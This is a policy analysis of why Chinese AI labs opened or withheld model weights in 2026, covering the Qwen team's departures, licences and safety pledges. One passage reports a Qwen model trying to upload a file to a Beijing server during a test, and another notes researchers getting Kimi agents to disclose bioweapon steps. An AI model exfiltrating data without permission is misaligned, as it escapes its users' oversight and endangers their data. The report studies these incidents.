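Press reports suggest that Alibaba's engineers and managers disagreed about how the company should make money from Qwen. Lin Junyang, who had led the project since 2022, announced his resignation on 4 March 2026. According to Caixin Global (2026), Yu Bowen, the head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant), left at the same time, and the coding researcher Hui Binyuan had left in January.

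Alibaba's plan to split the Qwen team into several independent units left Lin with much less to manage. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), executives admitted at an internal meeting that they had not explained the reorganisation well enough, and the company was trying to work out how open releases affected its API sales. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* says the reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to commercialise "seemed" to have pushed Lin out.

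It is also unclear how freely Lin left. VentureBeat quotes a colleague who wrote to him that "leaving wasn't your choice". KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that the Chinese outlet 36Kr confirmed Lin submitted his resignation himself on 3 March. Both can be true if he resigned because the new structure left him little to do.

These reports are better evidence of a dispute over organisation and money than of one over open weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was in charge, and first published the weights of a Max model five months after he left. If Lin had been the main defender of open weights, Alibaba should have become more closed without him, but by August it had become more open. Alibaba did close three models within a month of his resignation, which fits the story of managers overruling engineers who wanted openness.

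### The delays of spring 2026

AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* reported that Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, had all announced models that spring without publishing the weights. Each company said it was still refining its model and would open it eventually. The article described the similar wording as suspicious and suggested that regulators might have given every company the same guidance. It also raised the possibility that each company had decided separately that releasing the weights of its flagship model no longer made competitive sense.

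Within about three months of the first April reports, every company in the supposed pause except Alibaba had released a major new open model. AI-Radar's June 2026 survey lists Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5-Pro (April), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (mid-June) and MiniMax's M3 (around mid-June). Alibaba was the only major Chinese developer missing from the list.

A company can release a new open model without publishing the earlier one it held back. Alibaba's GitHub list goes from the small Qwen3.6 models to Qwen3.8, omitting Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, although Qwen3.6-Plus was more than four months old by mid-August. AI companies replace their models so quickly that after a long delay a developer may lose interest in opening an old one, and users have less reason to ask for it.

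Users can't hold a company to a promise to open a model "eventually", because it sets no deadline. Delays have been much shorter when the company gave even a rough date at launch (nine days for Qwen3.8-Max and 16 for Hy4).

### Revenue

If companies withhold weights to protect revenue, they should keep closed the models customers will pay most for and release the rest. Companies that can serve many customers themselves should also withhold more often. Alibaba mostly fits this pattern. Until August 2026 it sold its top models and opened smaller ones, and it has a large cloud business that it is still expanding. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. ByteDance also fits. The South China Morning Post gave revenue as the reason Alibaba and Zhipu held back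 models in the spring.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published in April 2026, makes a different financial argument, that Chinese companies have too little funding to keep giving away expensive models. By its count, investors from the Gulf had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. If lack of money were decisive, the start-ups should have been the first to close their models. But Alibaba, which is far richer, was the last to resume open releases of its best models, while Zhipu and Moonshot published theirs in June and July. ChinaTalk may still be right in the long run, but the releases in the first months after the article are evidence against its argument.

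Qwen3.8-Max is harder to explain by revenue. Alibaba opened its largest model in August, when it presumably wanted revenue as much as it had in May. It had plausible commercial reasons, since Moonshot had just published Kimi K3 and Alibaba sought a share of what other hosts earned from Qwen3.8. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes the decision as a change of business strategy. But Alibaba reversed the change in November, when Moonshot had again just published a strong model. Because the revenue explanation can so easily account for both decisions, the fact that it fits them is weak evidence for it.

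Alibaba's pricing offers some further support. Qwen4-Max cost $3.27 per task on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, down from $10.02 for Qwen3.8-Max, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). No other host can offer Qwen4-Max for less while its weights stay closed. Alibaba still has to compete with other companies' open models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 in Alibaba's own charts and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, as Stan reports.

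### Government pressure

Webster concludes in Transpacifica that other companies' releases in April pointed to a decision by Alibaba, not the government, to keep its new models closed. DeepSeek published V4 about three weeks after Alibaba launched the closed models, and Xiaomi published MiMo V2.5-Pro in the same month. An instruction from Beijing to stop releasing weights would probably have affected several companies at about the same time, and none of them would be likely to ignore it openly.

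The timing in November looks more suspicious, because Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the commerce ministry proposed new export controls on AI. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that the draft could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Yet Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft appeared, and Tencent published Hy4 four days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also lists API prices for Qwen4-Max in Singapore and Virginia, according to TecAdmin, so it has not held the model back from foreign customers. Officials may have warned Alibaba privately, or Alibaba may have been more cautious than its rivals about a rule not yet in force, but there is little evidence for either.

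Political pressure may even have made Alibaba more open. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and two days later Alibaba said it would open Qwen3.8. The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason. But Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech, so competition explains the timing equally well. The chair's statement from a government meeting at the conference where Xi spoke said governments should respect companies' "independent choices", which The Strategist reads as tolerance for closed models.

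### Safety

Alibaba's decisions in the summer of 2026 were the opposite of what we would expect if safety were the reason for keeping models closed. It kept Qwen3.7-Max closed and then published Qwen3.8-Max, which was much more capable. Alibaba reported that the older model scored 21.6 on DeepSWE, a test of difficult programming work, and the newer one scored 56.6. Programming skill is only a rough guide to danger, but it is closely related to the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

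Alibaba's safety claims for Qwen4-Max further weaken the safety case for withholding it. Stan reports that Alibaba removed material on offensive hacking from the training data and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, cites Reuters reporting that the company's internal tests found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Nobody outside Alibaba has confirmed those results, but if the company believes them, it has less safety reason to withhold Qwen4-Max than it had to withhold Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the hacking abilities of their November models, and both published the weights.

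Alibaba did not say that it kept Qwen4-Max closed for safety reasons, and it attached no safety condition to its promise of smaller open models. It sells Qwen4-Max to developers in general, whereas Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use and gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Keeping the weights closed does let Alibaba watch for misuse and cut off customers, which it may have valued after criticism of its open models. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

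Some Chinese developers have linked openness to security in general terms. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs". He argued that using both would help the ecosystem to develop and safeguard national security. This general argument doesn't explain why a company would keep a particular model closed.

Z.ai has come closest to giving safety as a reason for withholding a particular model. Before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, as Ding and Anderson report. In November it said it would release the weights of GLM-5.4 after completing safety measures. These are reasons to delay publication, and no Chinese developer is known to have said publicly that it would keep a finished model's weights closed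 permanently because the model was too dangerous to release.

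## What do the licences permit, and what can they forbid?

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, it attaches a licence that lets other people use them under certain conditions. DeepSeek's 2023 licence banned military use and ten other kinds of use. Most newer licences don't ban any particular use, but in 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba began requiring large hosting companies to make a deal with them first.

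### How a licence works

Copyright law generally forbids copying software without the owner's permission, which a licence grants in advance. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence allows nearly the same but also requires people to mark the files they change. Under both, the developer accepts no liability for damage that results from using the work.

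Other developers write their own terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which covered Qwen2.5-72B, allowed free commercial use, but a company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users had to ask Alibaba for a separate licence. Anyone who distributed a model they had improved using Qwen had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Users also had to defend Alibaba against claims arising from their use, and Alibaba disclaimed responsibility for the safety of the model and its output.

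If a user broke these terms, Alibaba could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete the model. But Alibaba can't delete the files itself, and breaches are hard to discover when the model runs on a private server.

The agreement puts disputes under Chinese law and gives the courts in Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction. If the user has no assets in China, Alibaba would need a foreign court to enforce a Hangzhou judgment.

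Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because a training algorithm, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, which binds only people who accepted it. Alibaba's agreement treats any use of the model as acceptance, but a court might not.

### How the bans on harmful use disappeared

In the preamble to its licence of 23 October 2023, DeepSeek (2023) noted concerns about misuse of large generative models. An attachment lists forbidden uses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, counts eleven categories in its *Use-Based Restrictions (Attachment A)*. They include military applications, the exploitation of minors, false or harassing content, and fully automated decisions that harm people's legal rights.

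DeepSeek tried to keep its bans in force when the model was passed on. Anyone who offered it to other people had to require them to comply too. A developer could publish a derivative model under a different licence only if that licence contained at least the same restrictions.

A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek used this licence for the weights of V2 and V3 and the MIT licence for their code. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence alone, describing it in the release note as "MIT licensed for clear open access". ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* records that the R1 repository displays the standard MIT text, which contains no list of forbidden uses, so DeepSeek dropped all eleven bans when it moved to the MIT licence.

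Convenience probably explains much of the change. Companies' lawyers already know the MIT licence, and nobody has to decide whether a new product falls into one of eleven categories. The usual definition of open source also excludes licences that forbid particular fields of use.

Alibaba had fewer restrictions to drop, because its 2024 agreement contained no list of prohibited harmful uses, only a general duty to obey applicable laws, including export controls. It released many Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. The change removed the earlier agreement's 100-million-user threshold.

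Tencent kept its restrictions longer. Its January 2025 licence for a 3D model came with an acceptable use policy and did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Its September licence for an image model excluded the same places. In July, it released a language model, Hunyuan-7B, under its Hunyuan Community License, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan*.

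The regional exclusion was stricter than a ban on particular uses, because a person in Paris had no permission to use the model even for harmless work, though the exclusion could not stop them from downloading it. Tencent presumably wanted to limit its exposure to foreign regulators. By November 2026, when it published Hy4 under Apache 2.0, it had dropped both the exclusion and the use policy for its flagship.

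### Moonshot and Alibaba ask hosts for a share

Moonshot released its earlier large Kimi models under a "modified MIT" licence rather than a plain one, requiring products above certain sizes to display the model's name. With Kimi K3 in July 2026, it added a condition aimed at inference hosts, which had been able to use the earlier models for free. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that the company had promised an open-source licence at launch. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, credits Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials.

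The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* begins much like the MIT licence, with permission to use, modify and sell the model "without restriction". It then defines "Model as a Service" as giving other people access to a language model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a business "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

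The threshold applies to the group's total revenue, not just its revenue from K3. A cloud company that earns $25 million from renting out servers would need an agreement before selling any access to K3. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The condition depends on what kind of company is using K3 as well as what it does with the model. A large retailer with no hosting business can build K3 into a shopping assistant without paying. Amazon would need an agreement for the same assistant because it also sells access to models through its cloud. Both companies are exempt if they use K3 internally or access it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

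The licence does not set a price. In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were early, and the parties had not settled how to split revenue, what data Moonshot would receive or how to audit token use. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms, Reuters' sources said.

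By then, more than ten companies offered K3 through an API, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Several, including Together AI and Modal, charged about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Such similar prices are surprising for an open model, because hosts pay different amounts for chips. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot set the other hosts' prices. But a host that must give Moonshot a large share of its revenue has less room to undercut it, so the new licence may weaken the price competition that made earlier open models cheap.

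Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8-Max. Until then, customers who ran Qwen in their own data centres had mostly paid nothing, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), citing a Reuters report. Under the new licence, according to 腾讯科技, a company whose group revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months needs separate permission to sell models as a service or offer an "AI Work Assistant". The threshold is higher than Moonshot's, but the licence covers more kinds of business. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the licence contains no explicit geographic restrictions.

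Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, without these conditions, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Most customers for the Max model have to go through a host, which Alibaba can charge. Users of the smaller model can run it themselves, so to charge for it Alibaba would have to find and bill many more parties.

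The table shows the main changes. A dash means that the named sources mention no such term.

| Date | Model (licence) | Commercial use and payment | Forbidden uses | Excluded regions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DeepSeek models, later including V2 and V3 (own licence) | Allowed, subject to the bans | Eleven categories | – | DeepSeek, ConductAtlas |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (own licence) | Free; separate licence above 100 million monthly users | No list; must obey applicable laws | None | Alibaba Cloud |
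| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (MIT) | Free | None | None | ConductAtlas |
| January 2025 | Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (own licence) | – | Acceptable use policy | EU, UK, South Korea | Tencent |
| 2025 | Many Qwen3 models (Apache 2.0) | Free | None | None | 腾讯科技 |
| September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (own licence) | – | – | EU, UK, South Korea | Tencent |
| Before July 2026 | Earlier open Kimi models (modified MIT) | Free; large products display the model's name | – | – | Webster and Xu, Willison |
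| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (own licence) | Free for most; separate agreement for hosts with group revenue above $20 million | No list; must obey applicable laws | None | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (own licence) | Free for most; separate licence for hosts and work-assistant companies with group revenue above $50 million | – | None | 腾讯科技, Forkast |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) | Free | None | None | eWeek |
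| November 2026 | Hy4 (Apache 2.0) | Free | None | None | ITHome |

The conditions that returned in 2026 are about money and attribution. On harmful use, the K3 licence requires only that users "comply with applicable laws and regulations", which they have to do anyway. The clause may still give Moonshot a licence claim against someone who uses K3 illegally, but it doesn't cover uses that are harmful but legal.

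The payment terms also give the US government a new way to restrict K3. *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that contracts with American companies expose Moonshot to American law much more than before. Reuters reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. If the listing stopped American hosts from dealing with Moonshot, they could not sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, whereas an MIT licence would not require one.

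### An example of misuse

Suppose a marketing agency in Singapore downloads DeepSeek V3 under the 2023 licence, fine-tunes it, and sells a service that writes false and harassing stories about its customers' rivals. The attachment to DeepSeek's licence forbids this use of the model.

DeepSeek would have to hear about the service from a victim, a journalist or a former employee. It would then need evidence that the service ran on V3. The agency might have advertised this, or left traces of V3 in the configuration files, as Rakuten did.

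With that evidence, DeepSeek could tell the agency to stop using the model. It could also ask Hugging Face to take down the fine-tuned version if the agency had posted it there, complain to the company that rents the agency its servers, or sue. If the agency's customers had written the stories themselves, DeepSeek could still object that the agency had not bound them to the same restrictions. An agency with an office, a bank account and a reputation would probably stop before the case reached court. DeepSeek might not win much in damages, though, because it gave the model away and would struggle to show a financial loss.

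ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License* notes that DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict access to the model after a violation, even remotely, but DeepSeek has no technical means of doing this to a downloaded copy such as the agency's. Nor could it retract the stories or recover copies that the agency had passed on. If the author were anonymous, DeepSeek would not know whom to contact.

The agency could also replace V3 with R1. As long as it kept the copyright notice, writing malicious stories would not breach R1's MIT licence. The victims could still sue the agency for defamation, whichever model it used.

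### Whether the bans help

The best argument for use restrictions is that many people obey them without a lawsuit. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image and video makers, Arunderan asked whether someone in the European Union could use Tencent's video model at all, and mentioned a rumour that a well-known creator had taken down a video because of the licence. The rumour is weak evidence, but the question shows a user hesitating over a licence that Tencent had little chance of enforcing against them. A company with a legal department has more to lose and would probably be more careful.

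Licences can also ban uses that are legal. Military use often is, but DeepSeek's 2023 licence banned it, which gave the company a basis for objecting to a defence contractor's use of the model even where no crime was committed. Such a ban is useful only if the developer wants to enforce it, and a Chinese company seems very unlikely to sue its own country's armed forces over a free model.

The bans barely deter criminals. Someone who uses a model for fraud or to break into a hospital's network already risks prison, and a possible claim from DeepSeek for breach of licence adds almost nothing to that risk. Arunderan's post suggests that restrictions can instead deter people who had no harmful plans. Honest companies also lose time while lawyers work out what vague categories such as harassment or discrimination cover.

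Licence terms can become less visible as people modify and republish a model. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed version of Alibaba's flagship. Its page lists NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement as the governing terms and refers to Alibaba's model for additional information. NVIDIA can't grant rights it doesn't have, so Alibaba's revenue threshold presumably still applies unless the two companies agreed otherwise, but a user could easily miss it. Users could also miss a ban on harmful use, even if the original licence required every later developer to repeat it.

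Licence terms that require payment are easier to enforce than terms that ban harmful use. A host has to advertise Kimi K3 in order to sell it, so Moonshot can find it on a public list of providers, but nobody advertises a fraud service to the model's developer. Moonshot also has a financial reason to pursue hosts that don't pay, while a developer that enforces a ban on harassment spends money on lawyers and draws attention to the misuse of its model.

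DeepSeek therefore gave up little protection against serious crime when it dropped its bans, but it lost a claim against identifiable companies whose conduct was harmful yet legal. Moonshot could recover some of that control through its separate agreements with hosts, by requiring them to watch for misuse and close offending accounts. Under such an agreement, unlike a public licence, Moonshot knows who the other party is and may have the right to inspect usage records. Reuters' source listed unresolved issues about revenue, data and auditing, but none about safety.

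## What have Chinese developers promised about releasing dangerous models?

Unlike a licence, which binds a model's users, a safety pledge binds the company that built the model. Most of the large Chinese developers signed a general pledge in December 2024, but it contains no promise never to publish the weights of a dangerous model, such as one that would help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot stated a narrower aim about hacking in October 2026, and by 4 December DeepSeek had published a framework with conditions for releasing weights.

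A pledge must cover publishing weights as well as running a service if it is to affect whether a company publishes a model. It also needs a threshold, meaning a test result or level of risk at which the company will withhold the model. It should specify who decides, whether anyone outside the company can check the decision, and what the company stands to lose if it publishes anyway.

### The AI Safety Commitments of 2024

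The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) issued the AI Safety Commitments with 17 first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). ByteDance takes part through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not among the first signatories.

There are six commitments.

1. Each company names a person responsible for safety, sets up a team to assess risks, and manages those risks throughout development and deployment. It sets its own risk baselines and adopts "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".
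2. Specialists try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, before each release or update. For large models the priorities are reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. The company protects its training data from tampering, encrypts business data and controls who can see what users upload.
4. It tests its own infrastructure for weaknesses and prepares for emergencies.
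5. It discloses its safety measures and tells the public what the model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry.
6. It researches the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Only the first commitment mentions open source. The Chinese text of the 2025 version, which kept the clause, reads 开源时采取相应的安全措施, or "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". The Chinese refers more directly to the act of release than the English does, but in both languages the measures accompany a release the company has already decided on. A developer could meet the commitment by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and putting a warning in the documentation, then publish the weights the same day.

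The baselines are just as flexible. In Chinese, they must fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which the official English version translates as "realistic". A company might set its baseline at the ability to help design a pathogen, or at a level that no model will reach for years. The general promise to disclose safety measures may include disclosing the baseline, but no clause requires a company to withhold a model that crosses it.

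The testing clause is the most useful of the six for a release decision because it requires tests before the weights are published. But the listed priorities do not include hacking or weapons. Testing whether a model gives sound medical advice reveals little about what a criminal could do with it.

Much of the rest protects the developer's own systems and customers. DeepSeek can encrypt the data of people who use its API, but it doesn't control the data of people who use V4.1 Flash through MWS Cloud in Russia.

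### The 2025 version and DeepSeek's absence

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, presented an expanded text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carries it in Chinese and English. Its listed initiators are the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions.

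The new version changes the sixth commitment and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and AI education. In the new sixth commitment, companies promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. This comes closer to addressing criminal use of downloaded weights, though the text does not specify any field or scenario.

The 2025 rewrite also removed all mention of bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots, which the sixth commitment of 2024 had included. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes the new version as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. That is fair for misuse, but the newer text has less on models that escape their developers' control.

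Elmgren and colleagues also write that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, saying there was no second round. The reader wrote that the 2025 text is the industry alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original commitments.

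The published text offers some support, because it lists no signatory companies. But it consists of commitments worded much like those of 2024, and does not read like a work plan. Elmgren and colleagues may have seen a list of companies that the published text omits. Either way, nothing suggests that DeepSeek withdrew its 2024 signature, and the clause on open source is practically the same in both versions.

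No 2026 version is known. In February 2026, China Daily reported that the latest International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, the same number as when the commitments began.

The alliance and CAICT have also produced more specialised texts. Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. In July 2025, CAICT launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and others. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists its four principles: safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international cooperation. These principles are too general to determine whether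 a company should publish a particular model.

### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one Chinese company, Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, joined on 7 February 2025, just before a follow-up summit in Paris.

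Under these commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and gives examples of models that would cross them. It explains how it will reduce the risks, and develops or deploys the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it cannot reduce the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

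The UK government put this last promise near the top of its press release and noted that it covered companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. In the Seoul text, companies promise not to go ahead if an assessment is bad enough. The Chinese commitments contain no equivalent promise.

The promise less obviously applies to publishing weights, because the text does not define "deploy". It mentions weights only in a promise to secure them before release. Engineers often say "deploy" when they mean running a model as a service and "release" when they mean publishing it. A company looking for a loophole could argue that the drafters knew the difference and left publication out.

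Publishing weights almost certainly counts as deployment, although the text does not say so explicitly. Meta and Mistral AI, both known for open-weight models, were among the first signatories, and the promise would hardly have restricted them if it did not cover publication. Excluding publication would also mean that a company could not sell supervised access to an intolerably dangerous model but could give the model to everyone.

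If publication does count, the promise should be stricter for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same abilities. Companies have to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. A developer that runs the model itself can include account checks and monitoring in that assessment, but after publication only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and some users will foreseeably remove them.

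The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If the best open Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months, Z.ai could also argue that none of its GLM models has ever qualified. But IBM and Samsung signed too, and neither led the world in AI models in 2024, so the drafters presumably had a wider group of models in mind.

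### The missing frameworks

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, including their thresholds, by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has tracked which companies have published one. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and South Korea's Naver, but none from China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not yet published a policy.

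Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were also on the list. But none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework ten months after the deadline, and neither Z.ai nor MiniMax is known to have published one since.

Zhipu agreed to publish a framework and not to release any model whose risks exceed its thresholds. It has published neither the framework nor any thresholds, so outsiders can tell that it broke the first promise but not whether it should have kept GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 closed.

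### What the companies say for themselves

Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai are not known to have published any frontier safety policy that sets a condition for releasing models. They publish more general commitments. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes Alibaba's principles for Qwen, including reliability, privacy and human oversight, and a Tencent safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. In Mint's account, neither document specifies a level of danger at which the company would keep a model's weights private.

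Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in November 2026 that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where it is possible to do harm, Ding and Anderson report. Tencent published the weights of Hy4 the same month, after reducing its hacking abilities. The company has reportedly not put a public figure on Yao's threshold. Z.ai also carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but it is not known to have named a result that would have stopped the release.

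Published safety test results could partly make up for missing policies, because outsiders could use them to judge each release. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for such results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

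The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The count starts years before anyone signed the commitments, and two of the nine companies, Moonshot and StepFun, are not among the first signatories. SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers. The companies may also have tested privately, which would satisfy the second commitment because it requires testing but not publication. The finding about frontier models is harder to excuse, because the signatories also promised to inform the public about their models' risks.

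Chinese researchers do know how to run such tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with an analysis of the risks of various Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues describe the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from frontier systems. The laboratory used testing software from AISI, Britain's AI testing body.

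Elmgren and colleagues mention no rule in the Shanghai framework about publishing weights. Any such rule would apply only to organisations that adopted the framework, and none of the big commercial developers is known to have done so.

### Moonshot's limit on hacking

Moonshot is not on the published list of signatories to the Chinese commitments, and it has not signed the Seoul commitments. But in October 2026 it stated a more specific limit than most signatories had. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

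Moonshot's statement is about open weights, so there is no argument over the meaning of "deploy". It also gives a rough threshold, which is that an open model should not be better at hacking than the best existing model. But this is only an aim, and it covers only hacking. Mint reports that Moonshot was already reviewing its safeguards after researchers got Kimi agents to reveal how to produce biological weapons.

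"Absolute frontier" appears to include closed models, which leaves Moonshot a lot of room to release capable models. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Even with the safety measures, K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor, and Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's closed model on a key benchmark.

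So Moonshot could publish its most capable hacking model so far and still keep to its aim, because a closed American model was slightly better. The limit will also rise whenever an American company improves its best model. And a Moonshot model is more dangerous than an Anthropic model with the same hacking score if only Anthropic can cut off a customer.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss. In July, it delayed the release for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result under controlled conditions.

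Training away a model's refusals before testing it is sensible because other people will do the same after release. If an intact model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers still don't know whether it could help once those refusals are gone. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety guardrails have appeared since OpenAI published it, so the company was right to plan for them.

OpenAI compared the results with existing open and closed models, concluded that gpt-oss did not pose "substantially" greater danger, and published the weights. A different result could have stopped the release, so the test was a real condition for release. The Chinese commitments require red-teaming before release, but they don't require anyone to test a model in this worsened form or to act on the results.

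The test also has weaknesses. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, object that OpenAI was measuring against a baseline that kept changing, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. Suppose danger could be measured on a scale, and each new open model could be 5% more dangerous than the last without counting as "substantially" worse. After ten releases, the newest model would be about 63% more dangerous than the starting point, and all ten would have passed.

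Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested their models privately. But if a company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, a more careful competitor can truthfully say that its own equally dangerous model adds little to what people can already download.

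The table sets out how each text deals with the points that matter for a release decision.

| Text | Does it cover publishing weights? | Threshold | Who decides | Outside check | Penalty for a breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Yes, but only by asking for "appropriate" measures | Each company's own baseline | Not stated; each company names a safety leader | General "oversight of all stakeholders" | None | China AI Industry Alliance |
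| Expanded version, 2025 | Yes, in nearly the same words | Each company's own baseline | Not stated; each company names a safety leader | As in 2024; CAICT also plans disclosure and testing with signatories | None | Secrss |
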